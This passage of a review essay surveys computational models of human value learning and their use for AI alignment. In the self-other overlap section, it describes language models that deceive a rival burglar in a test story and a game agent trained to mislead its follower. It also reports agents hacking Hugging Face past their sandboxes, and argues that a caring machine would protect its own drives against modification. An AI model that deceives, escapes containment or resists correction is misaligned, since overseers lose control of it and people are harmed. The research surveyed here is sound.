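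Segregation slowed the change. When people mostly formed attachments to those they already met often, it took about ten generations even at the 25% rate. Without internal alignment, there was little or no change whatever the rate, because external alignment only mixes values that somebody already holds.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also simulated a society that started with impartial values and let people form attachments mainly within their own group. Values did not become narrower, because impartial principles already cover members of one's own group. They suggest that this works as a "moral ratchet", but they included only positive attachments in this simulation. In a separate simulation of a single learner, hatred of one person was enough to narrow impartial values, so a society with feuds or frequent crime might well return to narrower values.

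The simulated people made choices using the same formula that the learner assumed, so the learner's success is not surprising. The simulations show that a learner with these built-in concepts could solve the problem, but they are not evidence that children solve it this way.

### Predicting answers to driving dilemmas

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) tested the hierarchical part of the model on people's answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the child and two adults inside it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report in *The Moral Machine experiment* that the site gathered 40 million decisions in ten languages.

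Kim and colleagues describe each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the people saved are young, are doctors or were crossing legally. An outcome's utility is a weighted sum of these features, and the softmax rule turns the difference between two utilities into a probability of swerving. Each person's weights vary around a group norm, as before, but this version also learns which weights are correlated. For example, people in a culture that values infants highly probably also value pregnant women highly.

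The test used 130,000 decisions by 10,000 visitors, who had each answered 13 dilemmas. Kim and colleagues drew samples of between 4 and 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

- one set of weights for everybody, attached to the site's characters rather than to general features;
- one set of weights for everybody, attached to the features;
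- separate weights for each person, with no group norm.

The full model was more accurate than each of these, and it kept improving as the sample grew. The model with no group norm did not improve, because it could not use one person's answers to predict another's. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't give percentages. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) gives a rough idea of the level. It rebuilt the model for a German study in which people drove a virtual car towards pedestrians, and reported 82% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

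In 22,451 judgments by 1,727 Americans, people also took longer over the dilemmas where the model put the probability of swerving close to one half. Kim and colleagues had not used response times to fit the weights, so this result is independent support for the model. They suggest that a machine could also learn from hesitation, since a long pause before a bad choice makes it more likely that the choice was a mistake. Hesitation would help only a learner that already assumes people are roughly sensible.

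Predicting people's answers is different from finding out what a car should do. The 18 features include being homeless, an executive or physically fit, and the model learns whatever weights people put on them. Sivill found that the German drivers valued the young above the old, and pointed out that a machine that copied them would discriminate by age.

### What the learner does not have to learn

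The starting kit is small, but it does a lot of the work.

| Built in | Learned |
|---|---|
| How good each outcome is for each person | How much people care about one another's welfare |
| The six principles | The weight that each person and group puts on each principle |
| Who is related to whom, and who belongs to which group | Who has a relationship of mutual help, and who belongs to the circle of cooperators |
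| The two meta-values and an attachment to a caregiver | The learner's own weights |

The first row matters most for value learning, because the learner is given in advance how much welfare everyone gets from every outcome. Its inputs would already include the fact that the cake-eater is better off with cake, and it would only have to infer how much other people care about that. So the model assumes a solution to the cake-eater problem and addresses the later question of how to weigh one person's good against another's.

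Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave open whether the six principles are innate, but they count an inclination to give other people's welfare some weight as part of the universal core of morality. Kinship and group membership are moral concepts here only because they serve in the formula as reasons to care about someone. People also use them for nonmoral purposes, such as guessing who will inherit a house or speak a certain language. The model does not need a moral module, because Bayesian inference and the weighing of costs and benefits are both domain-general.

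An engineer choosing the principles faces a trade-off, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge. A machine that tried to learn a separate α for every pair of people would learn slowly and generalise badly, but one with too few principles could not represent what some people value, however much it observed.

### Rules, rights and harm

The basic formula looks only at outcomes, so it cannot explain why most people would throw the switch but not push the man off the footbridge. In an appendix, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for breaking a rule. In place of Rᵢ, the formula would then use:

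Rᵢ − δᵢDᵢ(a)

Dᵢ(a) is how seriously action a breaks a rule that person i accepts, and δᵢ is how much i cares about rules compared with outcomes. This can reproduce both verdicts if pushing breaks the rule and throwing the switch doesn't. But D must then contain something like the distinction between means and side effects, which is the hard part of Mikhail's theory. The learning method of Nichols and colleagues, based on the size principle, might supply some of these rules.

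A finite penalty also means that a large enough benefit can outweigh a right. If the penalty for pushing someone equals the penalty for ten deaths, the formula forbids the push when it would save five people and recommends it when it would save twelve. Some people do think about rights this way. Those who think that a person's rights hold however many others would benefit need a different formula, or an infinite penalty, which would forbid the push even to save a city.

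Experiments with electric shocks point to another difficulty with the basic formula. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes studies in which people chose between different amounts of money and different numbers of painful shocks, either to themselves or to a stranger. On average, they demanded more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves. A simple weight on welfare would imply that they cared more about the stranger's pain than their own. But brain scans suggested another explanation, because in people who showed this pattern strongly, areas involved in valuing rewards responded less to money gained by hurting someone else. The basic formula doesn't allow for this, since in it the same sum adds the same welfare however the person got it.

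People look far more selfish in games where they only divide payoffs. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) found that people in these games weigh their own payoff roughly nine times as heavily as a stranger's. A machine that inferred a single weight from how people share would badly underestimate how reluctant they are to do harm. It would need separate weights for sharing and harming, or a rule against causing harm.

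Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues list further gaps. The formula cannot express the idea that people should receive shares in proportion to their merit or effort. It also does not account for roles. For example, parents may put their own child first on most days, but not when supervising a school trip.

### Tests and extensions

Later experiments suggest that adults judge other people's motives in roughly the way the model describes. In *Rational inferences about social valuation*, Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides (2023) showed participants how a partner had traded off welfare in a simple game and asked them to predict the partner's other decisions. The participants' predictions closely matched those of an ideal Bayesian observer given the same information.

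Stanley and colleagues had 83 people watch four computer-controlled characters divide payoffs and predict the characters' next choices. A Bayesian model with continuous weights on each person's payoff explained these predictions better than non-Bayesian models did, and better than over 15,000 models in which observers sort others into types, such as "selfish". When participants played with each other, antisocial preferences were more common than earlier studies had estimated. Kleiman-Weiner's principles allow no negative weights, so a learner that met a spiteful person would have to attribute the spite to personal hatred or to error.

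The same study found that people's priors were partly wrong. Before seeing any choices, participants correctly expected others to be mostly self-interested. But they wrongly expected others to mind being worse off than someone else more than being better off, when people actually minded being better off more. So a machine that copied human priors exactly would start with some mistakes, though evidence could correct this one.

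Sivill also tested different forms of the prior, and got better predictions by letting individuals differ more from the group norm than Kim and colleagues had assumed. Accuracy was highest, at 85.5%, when Sivill also used each driver's answers to general questions, such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others. Sivill interprets this as support for the role of moral rules. But the answers also gave the model more information about each driver, which could improve its predictions whether or not people follow rules.

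Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, simulated Moral Machine visitors whose weights did not follow a normal distribution. A neural network trained on 2,000 of these visitors predicted new ones better than a hierarchical model that wrongly assumed a normal distribution. The hierarchical model still beat a method with no prior, which had only eight answers from each person to learn from. When data about an individual are scarce, a slightly wrong prior can be much better than none. However, every simulated visitor used a weighted sum of the same features, so the comparison does not show what happens when the features are wrong.

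Choosing the features is probably the main obstacle to scaling up. Sivill tried the model on 20 more varied dilemmas, with subjects ranging from coma patients to bear attacks. Accuracy improved as the number of features rose to seven and then fell. With eleven features, the fitting procedure did not converge. Each dilemma involved only a few of the features, so the model had little evidence about any one of them. More data might fix this, but someone would still have to choose the right features.

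One solution is to let data guide that choice. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, started with a basic model of the Moral Machine answers and added features until it predicted about as well as a neural network, while keeping it readable to people. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) goes further by learning the moral contexts themselves. Its program used judgments of blame, neutrality or support from 101 people on 300 scenarios. For each kind of action, it groups the scenarios that people judged similarly and merges groups that are nearly the same. The program can discover a distinction that nobody gave it, such as one between attack and self-defence, but only if the scenarios include enough of both.

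De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, addresses the part that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues take for granted, which is what is good for each person. Most people have never had a chance to show that they would object to a scorpion in their bedroom, yet anyone can guess it, because people value their health and a scorpion threatens it. De Font-Reaulx therefore proposes that a machine should infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. The value of an outcome o is

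V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of some further outcome x, according to the person's own beliefs. If having flu is worth −10 to someone who thinks a vaccine cuts the risk from 30% to 10%, then being vaccinated is worth 2 to them, even if they get nothing else out of it.

This kind of structure is not specifically moral, and it could let a machine apply what it learns to situations that have never occurred. De Font-Reaulx proposes it without testing it in an experiment. The machine would still have to find out what people value for its own sake and decide what to do when a person's beliefs are false. Under this formula, someone who smokes because they think it is harmless values cigarettes, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help them smoke.

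## Mammalian drives, maternal instincts and hardwired guardrails

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give their learner the concept of kinship and let it learn how much kin matter. Other researchers would start with the more basic drives that make an animal care about its kin at all. Some want a machine to use a list of these drives as a guide to what humans value, while others want the machine to have such drives itself, so that it looks after people or obeys them.

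### Mammalian drives as a prior

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) informally divides human values into three parts: values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. A family's Sunday lunch, for example, might combine an old drive to feed one's children and keep them close, the ability to plan a meal, and a local Sunday tradition.

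For the mammalian part, Sarma and Hay use a list of seven emotional systems by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who locate them mainly in old parts of the brain beneath the cortex. The last column gives an example of what each system might lead a value learner to expect.

| System | What it does in mammals | A possible expectation about people |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Drives exploration and supports the other systems | They will make an effort to find things out |
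| RAGE | Directs attacks at a particular threat | What they do in anger may not be what they want for long |
| FEAR | Makes an animal freeze, then flee | Being afraid is bad in itself |
| LUST | Drives courtship and reproduction | Sexual partners matter to them |
| CARE | Produces tenderness, especially towards offspring | Their children's welfare matters to them |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Causes distress at separation | Losing someone they love is very bad |
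| PLAY | Produces mock fights, friendship and practice | An apparent attack may be a game |

Sarma and Hay argue that a machine with better starting assumptions needs fewer examples, and so makes fewer harmful mistakes while learning. They imagine a household robot that correctly realizes the family pet is nutritious but doesn't realize the family loves it. A robot that already expected mammals to become attached to those they live with would need very little evidence to learn to leave the pet alone.

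A prior of this kind can also help choose between explanations that Occam's razor can't separate. Suppose a father pulls his daughter out of the path of a car. He may want her to be safe and act sensibly, or he may want her to be hurt and always do the opposite of what would achieve that. The rescue fits both explanations equally well, but if the machine's prior makes a parent 999 times more likely to want a child safe than hurt, the odds stay at 999 to 1. The prior helps less with the cake-eater, because cake and salad are both food.

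People also act against their drives. A machine that relied heavily on a list of mammalian drives might treat a hunger strike as a mistake and try to feed the striker. Sarma and Hay expect observation to refine the mammalian starting point, and imagine a machine that learns the rest from human literature, films and the internet. But the machine could not tell from the refusal alone whether someone refusing food was putting a cause above hunger or making a terrible mistake.

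They also hope that shared drives will make human disagreements easier to resolve. If one friend wants Indian food and another wants Italian, the first may just want spice and the second noodles, in which case a Thai restaurant would suit both. Some conflicts between cultures may be like this. But in others, the shared drive causes the conflict, as when both sides want the same land for their own children.

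Panksepp's list is disputed. He relied heavily on experiments in which electrical stimulation of particular brain areas made animals attack, flee or explore. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett denies that each emotion has its own inherited circuit, and argues that the brain constructs emotions from more general ingredients, including learned concepts. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux accepts that circuits for defence are inherited, but objects to calling them fear circuits, because they could make an animal freeze without making it feel afraid. Researchers also disagree about what belongs on the list. Panksepp classed disgust as a reaction of the senses rather than an emotional system, although moral foundations theory gives it a central role in the sanctity foundation.

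Sarma and Hay deliberately leave such controversies aside. LeDoux's objection matters little if a machine only needs to predict what people avoid. Barrett's is more serious, because if emotions vary a lot between cultures, a universal list would make the machine's predictions wrong for some people. If the list were only a rough prior, the machine could still correct it as it learned, which is an advantage over building the list in as a fixed set of drives.

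Sarma and Hay do not clearly separate these two uses. Their phrase "initial goal structure" covers both what a machine assumes about people and what it pursues itself. Knowing about RAGE will help a machine understand people better, but it could be dangerous if it has RAGE itself. An engineer who wanted to copy mammalian drives would presumably choose CARE and leave out several others, although no mammal has CARE alone.

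### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, told a conference in August 2025 that AI should have a "maternal instinct" (Rogelberg, 2025). He said people should relate to AI as a baby does to its mother, instead of trying to dominate it.

Hinton expects AI systems to become far more intelligent than humans and thinks trying to force them to submit is misguided, so he looks for a case where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. According to commentary in illuminem, the only workable model he finds is a mother controlled by her baby. The baby cannot outwit or overpower its mother, but it gets what it needs because she instinctively cares when it cries.

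In a post that appears in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*, Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, pointed out that political, business and military leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are. So babies are not the only example of less intelligent people controlling more intelligent ones. But the staff are only somewhat smarter, and they depend on their salaries and have to obey the law. These constraints might not hold back a machine far more capable than everyone else.

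Even if the mother and baby were the only case, it would show only that such a drive is possible, not that anyone knows how to build one. "Control" is also too strong a word, since a baby can influence when it is fed but not where the family lives.

Hinton repeated the proposal at a summit in New York in spring 2026. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that it started an argument among cognitive scientists, partly over whether AI is a new kind of entity or a prediction tool. He returned to the proposal on 20 October 2026 at the Starmus festival in Tenerife. According to Magdaleno's account of the talk, *KI als Mutter* (2026), Hinton wants superintelligent AI to resemble a mother caring for a helpless baby, not an obedient assistant. He thinks AI will probably far surpass people at practically every intellectual task within the next decade.

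Hinton does not treat the instinct as a complete solution. *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, at the same festival, he questioned whether a protective drive would last in systems that can change their own code. A few days earlier, *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Hinton had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

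### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, responded in August 2025 that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of his own. The Decoder describes LeCun's version, objective-driven AI, in which a system can act only to achieve the goals people give it and must stay within fixed guardrails. These would include empathy and subservience to humans, along with many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares them to the instincts and drives that evolution built into animals, including the instinct to look after their young.

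In the architecture LeCun proposes, the machine uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of each possible action. A fixed part, the intrinsic cost, scores these results, and the machine searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. Suppose a robot carrying coffee across a room can take a short route that passes very close to a toddler or a longer one that does not. If the short route has a cost of 2 for time and 100 for danger, and the long route has a cost of 5 for time, the robot takes the long one. Learning can improve the robot's predictions, but it cannot change the intrinsic cost. A typical language model instead learns good conduct in the same adjustable weights that store everything else, so later training can alter it.

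LeCun and Hinton disagree more than LeCun's reply suggests. LeCun wants machines to submit, while Hinton thinks submission is the wrong aim. The difference would matter if someone ordered a machine to hurt another person, because empathy and submission would then conflict and LeCun would have to decide which guardrail takes priority. A submissive machine is only as safe as the people who give it orders, while the safety of a maternal one depends on its judgment of what is good for them.

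LeCun's more recent statements concern engineering standards more than instincts. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about incidents such as one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that an AI takeover was science fiction and that, with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jets.

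His explanation of the hacking also raises a problem for guardrails. A sandbox is a fixed barrier too, and its designers presumably expected it to hold. LeCun could reply that a machine may try to escape a sandbox but has no reason to get around a guardrail that is part of its own objective. That is true only if the guardrail measures what its designers intended.

### Can a machine have a parental instinct?

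"Don't run people over" is a short rule in English, but a machine needs a detector to identify people in the numbers it receives. If that detector is fixed in advance, it will miss some people, such as someone in an unusual costume. A machine searching for the most efficient action could then treat a route through that person as safe. If the detector keeps learning, what it classifies as a person can change, which changes the guardrail even though nobody has edited the rule.

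Evolution must have solved some version of this problem, since mothers recognise and look after their babies. That is a good reason to think a solution exists, but it does not show engineers what it is. Neither Hinton's analogy nor LeCun's list of guardrails identifies it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has tried to work out in much more detail how the brain could produce social drives.

Another objection is that a machine lacks the body chemistry behind parental care. Sarma and Hay associate CARE with the brain's hypothalamus and the hormone oxytocin. But oxytocin is a signal, and software might reproduce its effect, for example by giving more weight to a cry for help. Fathers and adoptive parents can also be devoted to a child without having been pregnant. The missing chemistry would matter more if safety required the machine to feel love rather than to act reliably in people's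 interests.

A mother's instinct is hard to remove because she cannot simply rewrite her hypothalamus, but developers can edit a program, and an advanced program might edit itself. Defenders of giving machines maternal instincts can answer that a loving mother would refuse a pill that stopped her from caring about her child, so a caring machine would protect its own instinct. This is a reasonable argument about deliberate changes, but it doesn't cover gradual changes during training that the machine does not notice or understand. It also implies that a machine would protect a defective instinct, just as a smothering mother would refuse the pill.

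Parental care is also selective. A bear that is devoted to her cubs can be dangerous to hikers. Someone would have to decide whether an AI system's "baby" was its user, the company that made it, or humanity as a whole. Engineers could choose a wider target than evolution did, and LeCun notes that people and many other species already protect more than their own offspring. But people often feel protective of whatever looks helpless, including baby seals and cartoon characters. A machine whose care was triggered as easily might look after things that do not need it and neglect adults who do.

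Finally, parents overrule their children. They pull a toddler out of the road without asking, but adults want to be free to climb mountains and leave safe jobs. Good parents give their children more freedom as they grow up, but people might never become as capable as the machines Hinton expects. Engineers could add respect for people's choices, but the machine would still have to learn which choices people want to make for themselves, so a maternal instinct would not replace value learning.

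Hinton could accept much of this, because he thinks the alternative to an overbearing protector is worse. He told CNN, "if it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me". Anyone who doubts that those are the only two options has less reason to accept the risks of such a protector.

### Training a model to treat others like itself

Some researchers have tried to give AI systems something like empathy, though they have not built a maternal instinct. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) started from the finding that people's brains respond to other people's pain partly as they do to their own. This overlap is greater in people who have performed extreme acts of altruism and smaller in people with psychopathic traits. The researchers tried to produce a similar overlap in language models.

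The researchers tested the models with a story in which the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains an expensive object and another contains a cheap one, and only the model knows which is which. In the story, the model wants to steal the expensive object. Bob wants it too, and asks where it is. If the model directs Bob to the cheap object, the researchers count the answer as deceptive.

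For training, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed in who was involved. In one prompt, the model planned to steal an object and had to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob planned to steal it and the model had to suggest a room to Bob. They ran the model on both prompts, recorded the activations (the numbers that represent its internal state) at one layer, and adjusted the model to reduce the average squared difference between them:

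Loss = (1/n) Σₖ (selfₖ − otherₖ)²

Here selfₖ and otherₖ are the values of activation k for the two prompts, and n is the number of activations. The formula has no term for honesty. But a model choosing a room for itself would name the one with the expensive object, so if it processes Bob's question the same way, it should tell Bob the truth.

The researchers trained three models five times each, with different random seeds, and tested every version on 250 stories with new objects and rooms. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

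| Model | Before training | When asked to be honest, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

This is a large effect, and the models lost little general ability. On a standard test marked out of ten, the two larger models lost less than half a point and the smallest lost nothing. The models could also still tell themselves apart from Bob. When a model and Bob had seen an object in different places, the two smaller models always said correctly where Bob thought it was, and the largest did so 95.2% of the time.

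The training carried over unevenly to new stories. In a treasure hunt story, the two larger models' deception rates fell from about 100% to zero, but the smallest model still deceived Bob 99.7% of the time. In a story about escaping from a locked room, the smallest model's deception rate fell from 98.8% to 59.2%, while the larger models' rates fell below 7%. So the larger models learned more than how to answer one question, though all the stories involve a rival who wants to know where something is.

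The trained models did not quite learn empathy in the moral sense. They help a burglar find what he wants to steal, and the owner's interests don't affect their answers. It is also unclear whether Bob's wishes affect them, because a model could produce the same answers by naming the valuable room no matter who asked.

The language-model experiment gives no evidence about durability, because the researchers did not later train the models on anything that would reward deception. A second experiment, in a simple computer game, comes closer to testing it. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the real goal, and a red agent follows it. The researchers rewarded the blue agent when the red one came close to the fake landmark, and it learned to lead its follower there. They then trained it for another 10,000 episodes with the same reward but added a version of the overlap loss. It ended up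 behaving much like an agent never rewarded for deception.

The overlap therefore persisted despite a reward for deceiving, but only while the researchers were still training for it. The loss in this game also made the blue agent's network respond more similarly whether or not the red agent was nearby. An agent that ignores its follower will also head straight for the goal, so inattention could explain the result as well as empathy could. Carauleanu and colleagues added a term to preserve the agent's other behaviour, which limits this effect but may not remove it. They suggest testing the method next on models that hide their intentions over long periods.

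### Moral rewards in a repeated game

Developers usually align language models by training them on people's preferences between answers, which leaves the values implicit. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) instead wrote moral values into the reward function for Gemma2-2b, a small model with about two billion parameters. They call these rewards intrinsic because the rewards score the model's conduct by a moral standard rather than just by what it wins.

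The model played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each player might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. In each round, defecting then earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, but both players score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

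A utilitarian reward adds the two players' points together. If the other player cooperates, the model's reward is 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If the other player defects, the reward is 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Cooperating always earns 2 more, so training on this reward encourages the model to keep cooperating even with a player who defects every time.

A deontological reward, which concerns duties rather than results, penalises the model for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round. With a penalty of 3, betraying a player who goes on cooperating earns 1 point instead of 4, so cooperating is better. Defecting against someone who has just defected carries no penalty, so the model can defend itself. Both rewards are easier to inspect than values hidden in thousands of human preferences. But the game labels its moves "cooperate" and "defect", and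 outside it the model would have to work out what counts as a betrayal.

Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make a model give up a selfish strategy it had learned, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. Larger models may benefit too. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) found that similar rewards made a 27-billion-parameter model's conduct much more resistant to pressure, but the model's accuracy on a test of ethical judgment fell from 78% to 66.5%.

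Rewards can also teach a model to apply a moral theory to written dilemmas. *MoralReason* (2025) reports that training on utilitarian reasoning raised a model's score for agreement with that theory on unfamiliar dilemmas from 0.207 to 0.964. Training on deontological reasoning raised the corresponding score from 0.207 to 0.657. The same method taught two theories that often conflict, so its success doesn't show that the theory developers choose is a good one.

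These rewards differ from an instinct because they operate only during training. A mother's brain keeps making her child's distress unpleasant to her throughout her life, which can correct bad habits as she learns. Once Tennant and colleagues stopped training their model, it kept the habits it had learned, but the reward formula no longer affected it. Their moral rewards also undid a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier, so later selfish rewards could presumably undo moral habits in the same way. To make the moral tendency last, developers would have to keep the moral reward active in all later training and stop anyone, including the machine, from changing it. LeCun's fixed intrinsic cost is meant to do this, but it would still need a reliable way to recognise people and harm.

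## Values as learned associations: the case against inherited moral knowledge

An engineer who wants to give a machine a parental instinct has to attach a reward to a concept, such as "person", that the machine has not learned yet. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that evolution faced the same problem and mostly did not solve it. If so, people build their values about honesty and friendship from simpler rewards and experience, rather than being born with them.

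### Pointing at a concept that does not exist yet

Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, starts with an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees. The system will form a concept of a tree during training, and the engineer wants to reward it according to its estimate of how many trees exist. But before training, nobody can predict which parts of the network will represent trees, or in what form. The engineer therefore can't write a program beforehand that finds the concept and reads off the estimate.

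Genes are in a similar position. Suppose evolution favoured people who feel bad about cheating a friend. The most direct way to produce that feeling runs into trouble at the third step:

1. The brain needs a detector that becomes active when the person thinks about cheating a friend.
2. A connection must run from this detector to a circuit that produces an unpleasant feeling.
3. The detector must take its input from the cells that represent "friend" and "cheating".
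4. Children learn these concepts over several years, and probably store them in different cells from one another.
5. Genes therefore cannot specify in advance which cells the detector should listen to.

Genes help produce every concept, because they build the brain that learns it. Turner claims only that they cannot build a circuit that responds only to one particular learned concept. The senses are different because signals from the eye arrive along predictable routes, so genes could build a rough detector for cute faces and connect it to reward. Turner's argument therefore allows an innate liking for babies' faces but not an innate disapproval of betrayal.

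One could reply that a concept might end up in roughly the same place in everyone's brain, as the area for recognizing written words does in people who can read. Turner answers that people born blind develop very different functional areas. A detector fixed on the place where sighted people represent other people would probably miss that representation in a blind person, yet blind people care about others too. This is a good argument against a detector tied to a fixed location, but a detector might find the representation in some other way.

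Readers of Turner's essay suggested, among other things, that genes might store a few rough tests for a concept and attach a feeling to whichever brain cells pass most of them. The tests for death, for instance, might be that it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves an enemy harmless. Turner replied that many of these clues are learned concepts too, so genes would also have to find them.

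The other suggestion starts from the fact that animals regulated hunger and fled danger long before the cortex evolved. If the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, its concept of an armed stranger will become tied to fear without any circuit having to locate that concept. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the mechanism works for abstract concepts.

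Turner put the probability that genes directly access several interesting mental events at about 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%. These estimates depend heavily on what "directly" means, since a reader who counts bodily signals as direct access could accept all of Turner's facts and give a far higher probability. Steven Byrnes has tried to describe in detail an indirect route, in which innate circuits steer learning.

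### Shards

Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory to explain how values could form without innate detectors for abstract concepts. A shard is an influence on decisions that is built up by past rewards and activated in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives an example in which someone tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the smile triggers a reward. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as "tell a joke" or "spend time with my friend", so they come more easily next time. After many such rewards, the person has a friendship shard, even though the innate circuit only had to detect a smile.

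Shards can conflict, and Turner and Pope compare settling on a plan to bidding. If someone is hungry and the last slice of cake belongs to a friend, one shard pushes them towards eating it and another towards leaving it. The result depends on how strongly the situation activates each shard. This would explain why the same person can be generous at dinner and selfish in traffic. On this theory, a person's values are the whole collection of shards, which need not follow a consistent ranking.

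*Shard Theory*, a later paper comparing the theory with findings from psychology and neuroscience, notes that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which animals learn to respond to particular cues. But it finds that the theory neglects top-down influences, which can make value learning less dependent on local experience. For example, someone who reads an argument about animal suffering may give up meat at home, at work and on holiday at once, without having been rewarded for refusing it in each place.

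### Language and feeling

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, gives language and culture a much larger role. In Millidge's account, children learn concepts such as "fair" and "promise" mainly by predicting what the people around them say and do. Praise and blame then attach good or bad feelings to these concepts. Innate drives have some influence, but they leave many choices open when people are fed and safe. People then tend to ask what they should do, and they get most of the answer from their culture.

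Millidge thinks the brain stores concepts roughly as points in a space, with related ones close together, so a feeling about one concept spreads to its neighbours. Suppose a point's first coordinate determines how good the concept feels. Loyalty, at (1, 0), scores 1, and a proposed tax, at (0, 1), scores 0. The brain learns which ideas occur together, so if politicians keep mentioning the tax with loyalty, a listener's brain may move the tax to (0.6, 0.8). The tax would then score 0.6, although nobody has given a reason to support it. Millidge uses this mechanism to explain propaganda, and why people's opinions on logically unrelated political issues often go together.

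Millidge's account explains better than shard theory how a conversation can change someone's values. It also allows for hunger strikes, in which a person's cause outweighs a basic drive. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, similarly argues that robust agreement in values requires language, because simpler signals cannot carry enough information. A smile, for example, can show approval of an act, but not which feature of the act prompted it. However, Millidge presents the account as speculative, and language cannot be the only source of values, since toddlers try to help people before they can say much about why.

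Sotala connects values to feelings more closely. Reinforcement learning distinguishes the reward of a situation from its value, which is how much reward a learner can expect from that situation onwards. In a simple case where one situation s leads to the next, s′,

V(s) = r(s) + γV(s′)

where r(s) is the immediate reward and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come later. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards. The pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a concept would be at least part of the brain's way of storing V.

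Feelings spread backwards, as the formula suggests. Someone who is afraid of snakes may begin to dread the zoo, and then any occasion when a friend might suggest going. Sotala also cites a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, it represented some different-looking screens as similar because they had similar values. A concept like "unfair" would have to group situations in the same way, since a rigged election and a stolen biscuit look nothing alike.

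Two of Sotala's other examples are harder to explain by learning alone. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but rats that lack salt begin to want it before they have tasted it in that state. A bodily need can therefore change a learned value at once, without new rewards. People feel sad about events that have nothing physical in common, such as a death and a missed opportunity, because they judge that something is gone for good. If genes link the idea of permanent loss to sadness, they can access the kind of abstract concept that Turner thinks they cannot. But people might instead learn this link, starting from simple losses such as a parent leaving the room.

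### Moral competence from general learning

None of these accounts explains very well why children's values should be moral ones rather than just habits that benefit them. The philosopher Peter Railton tries to fill this gap. *Moral Learning* (Railton, 2017) argues that general learning can produce moral understanding without an innate moral faculty. Railton uses "moral understanding" to mean evaluations that are impartial, general, consistent and independent of authority, that take harm and benefit to others seriously, and that guide what a person does.

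Railton objects that a child with innate rules would still have to learn how to apply them. A baby born with a rule against harm, for example, would have to learn to tell harm from help and an accident from an attack. Once a child has learned all this from experience, there is much less left for an innate rule to explain.

Infants depend on other people, so they have a strong incentive to learn to predict them. A child who considers only its own point of view will predict badly. For example, an adult who favours the child today may favour someone else tomorrow, so it is useful to notice favouritism even while benefiting from it. Railton compares this learning to the way rats learn a maze. Rats build a map that does not depend on where they are standing, and while they rest, their brain activity traces short cuts they have never taken. A child with a similar map of social life could represent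 a quarrel without taking either side, which is a step towards impartiality.

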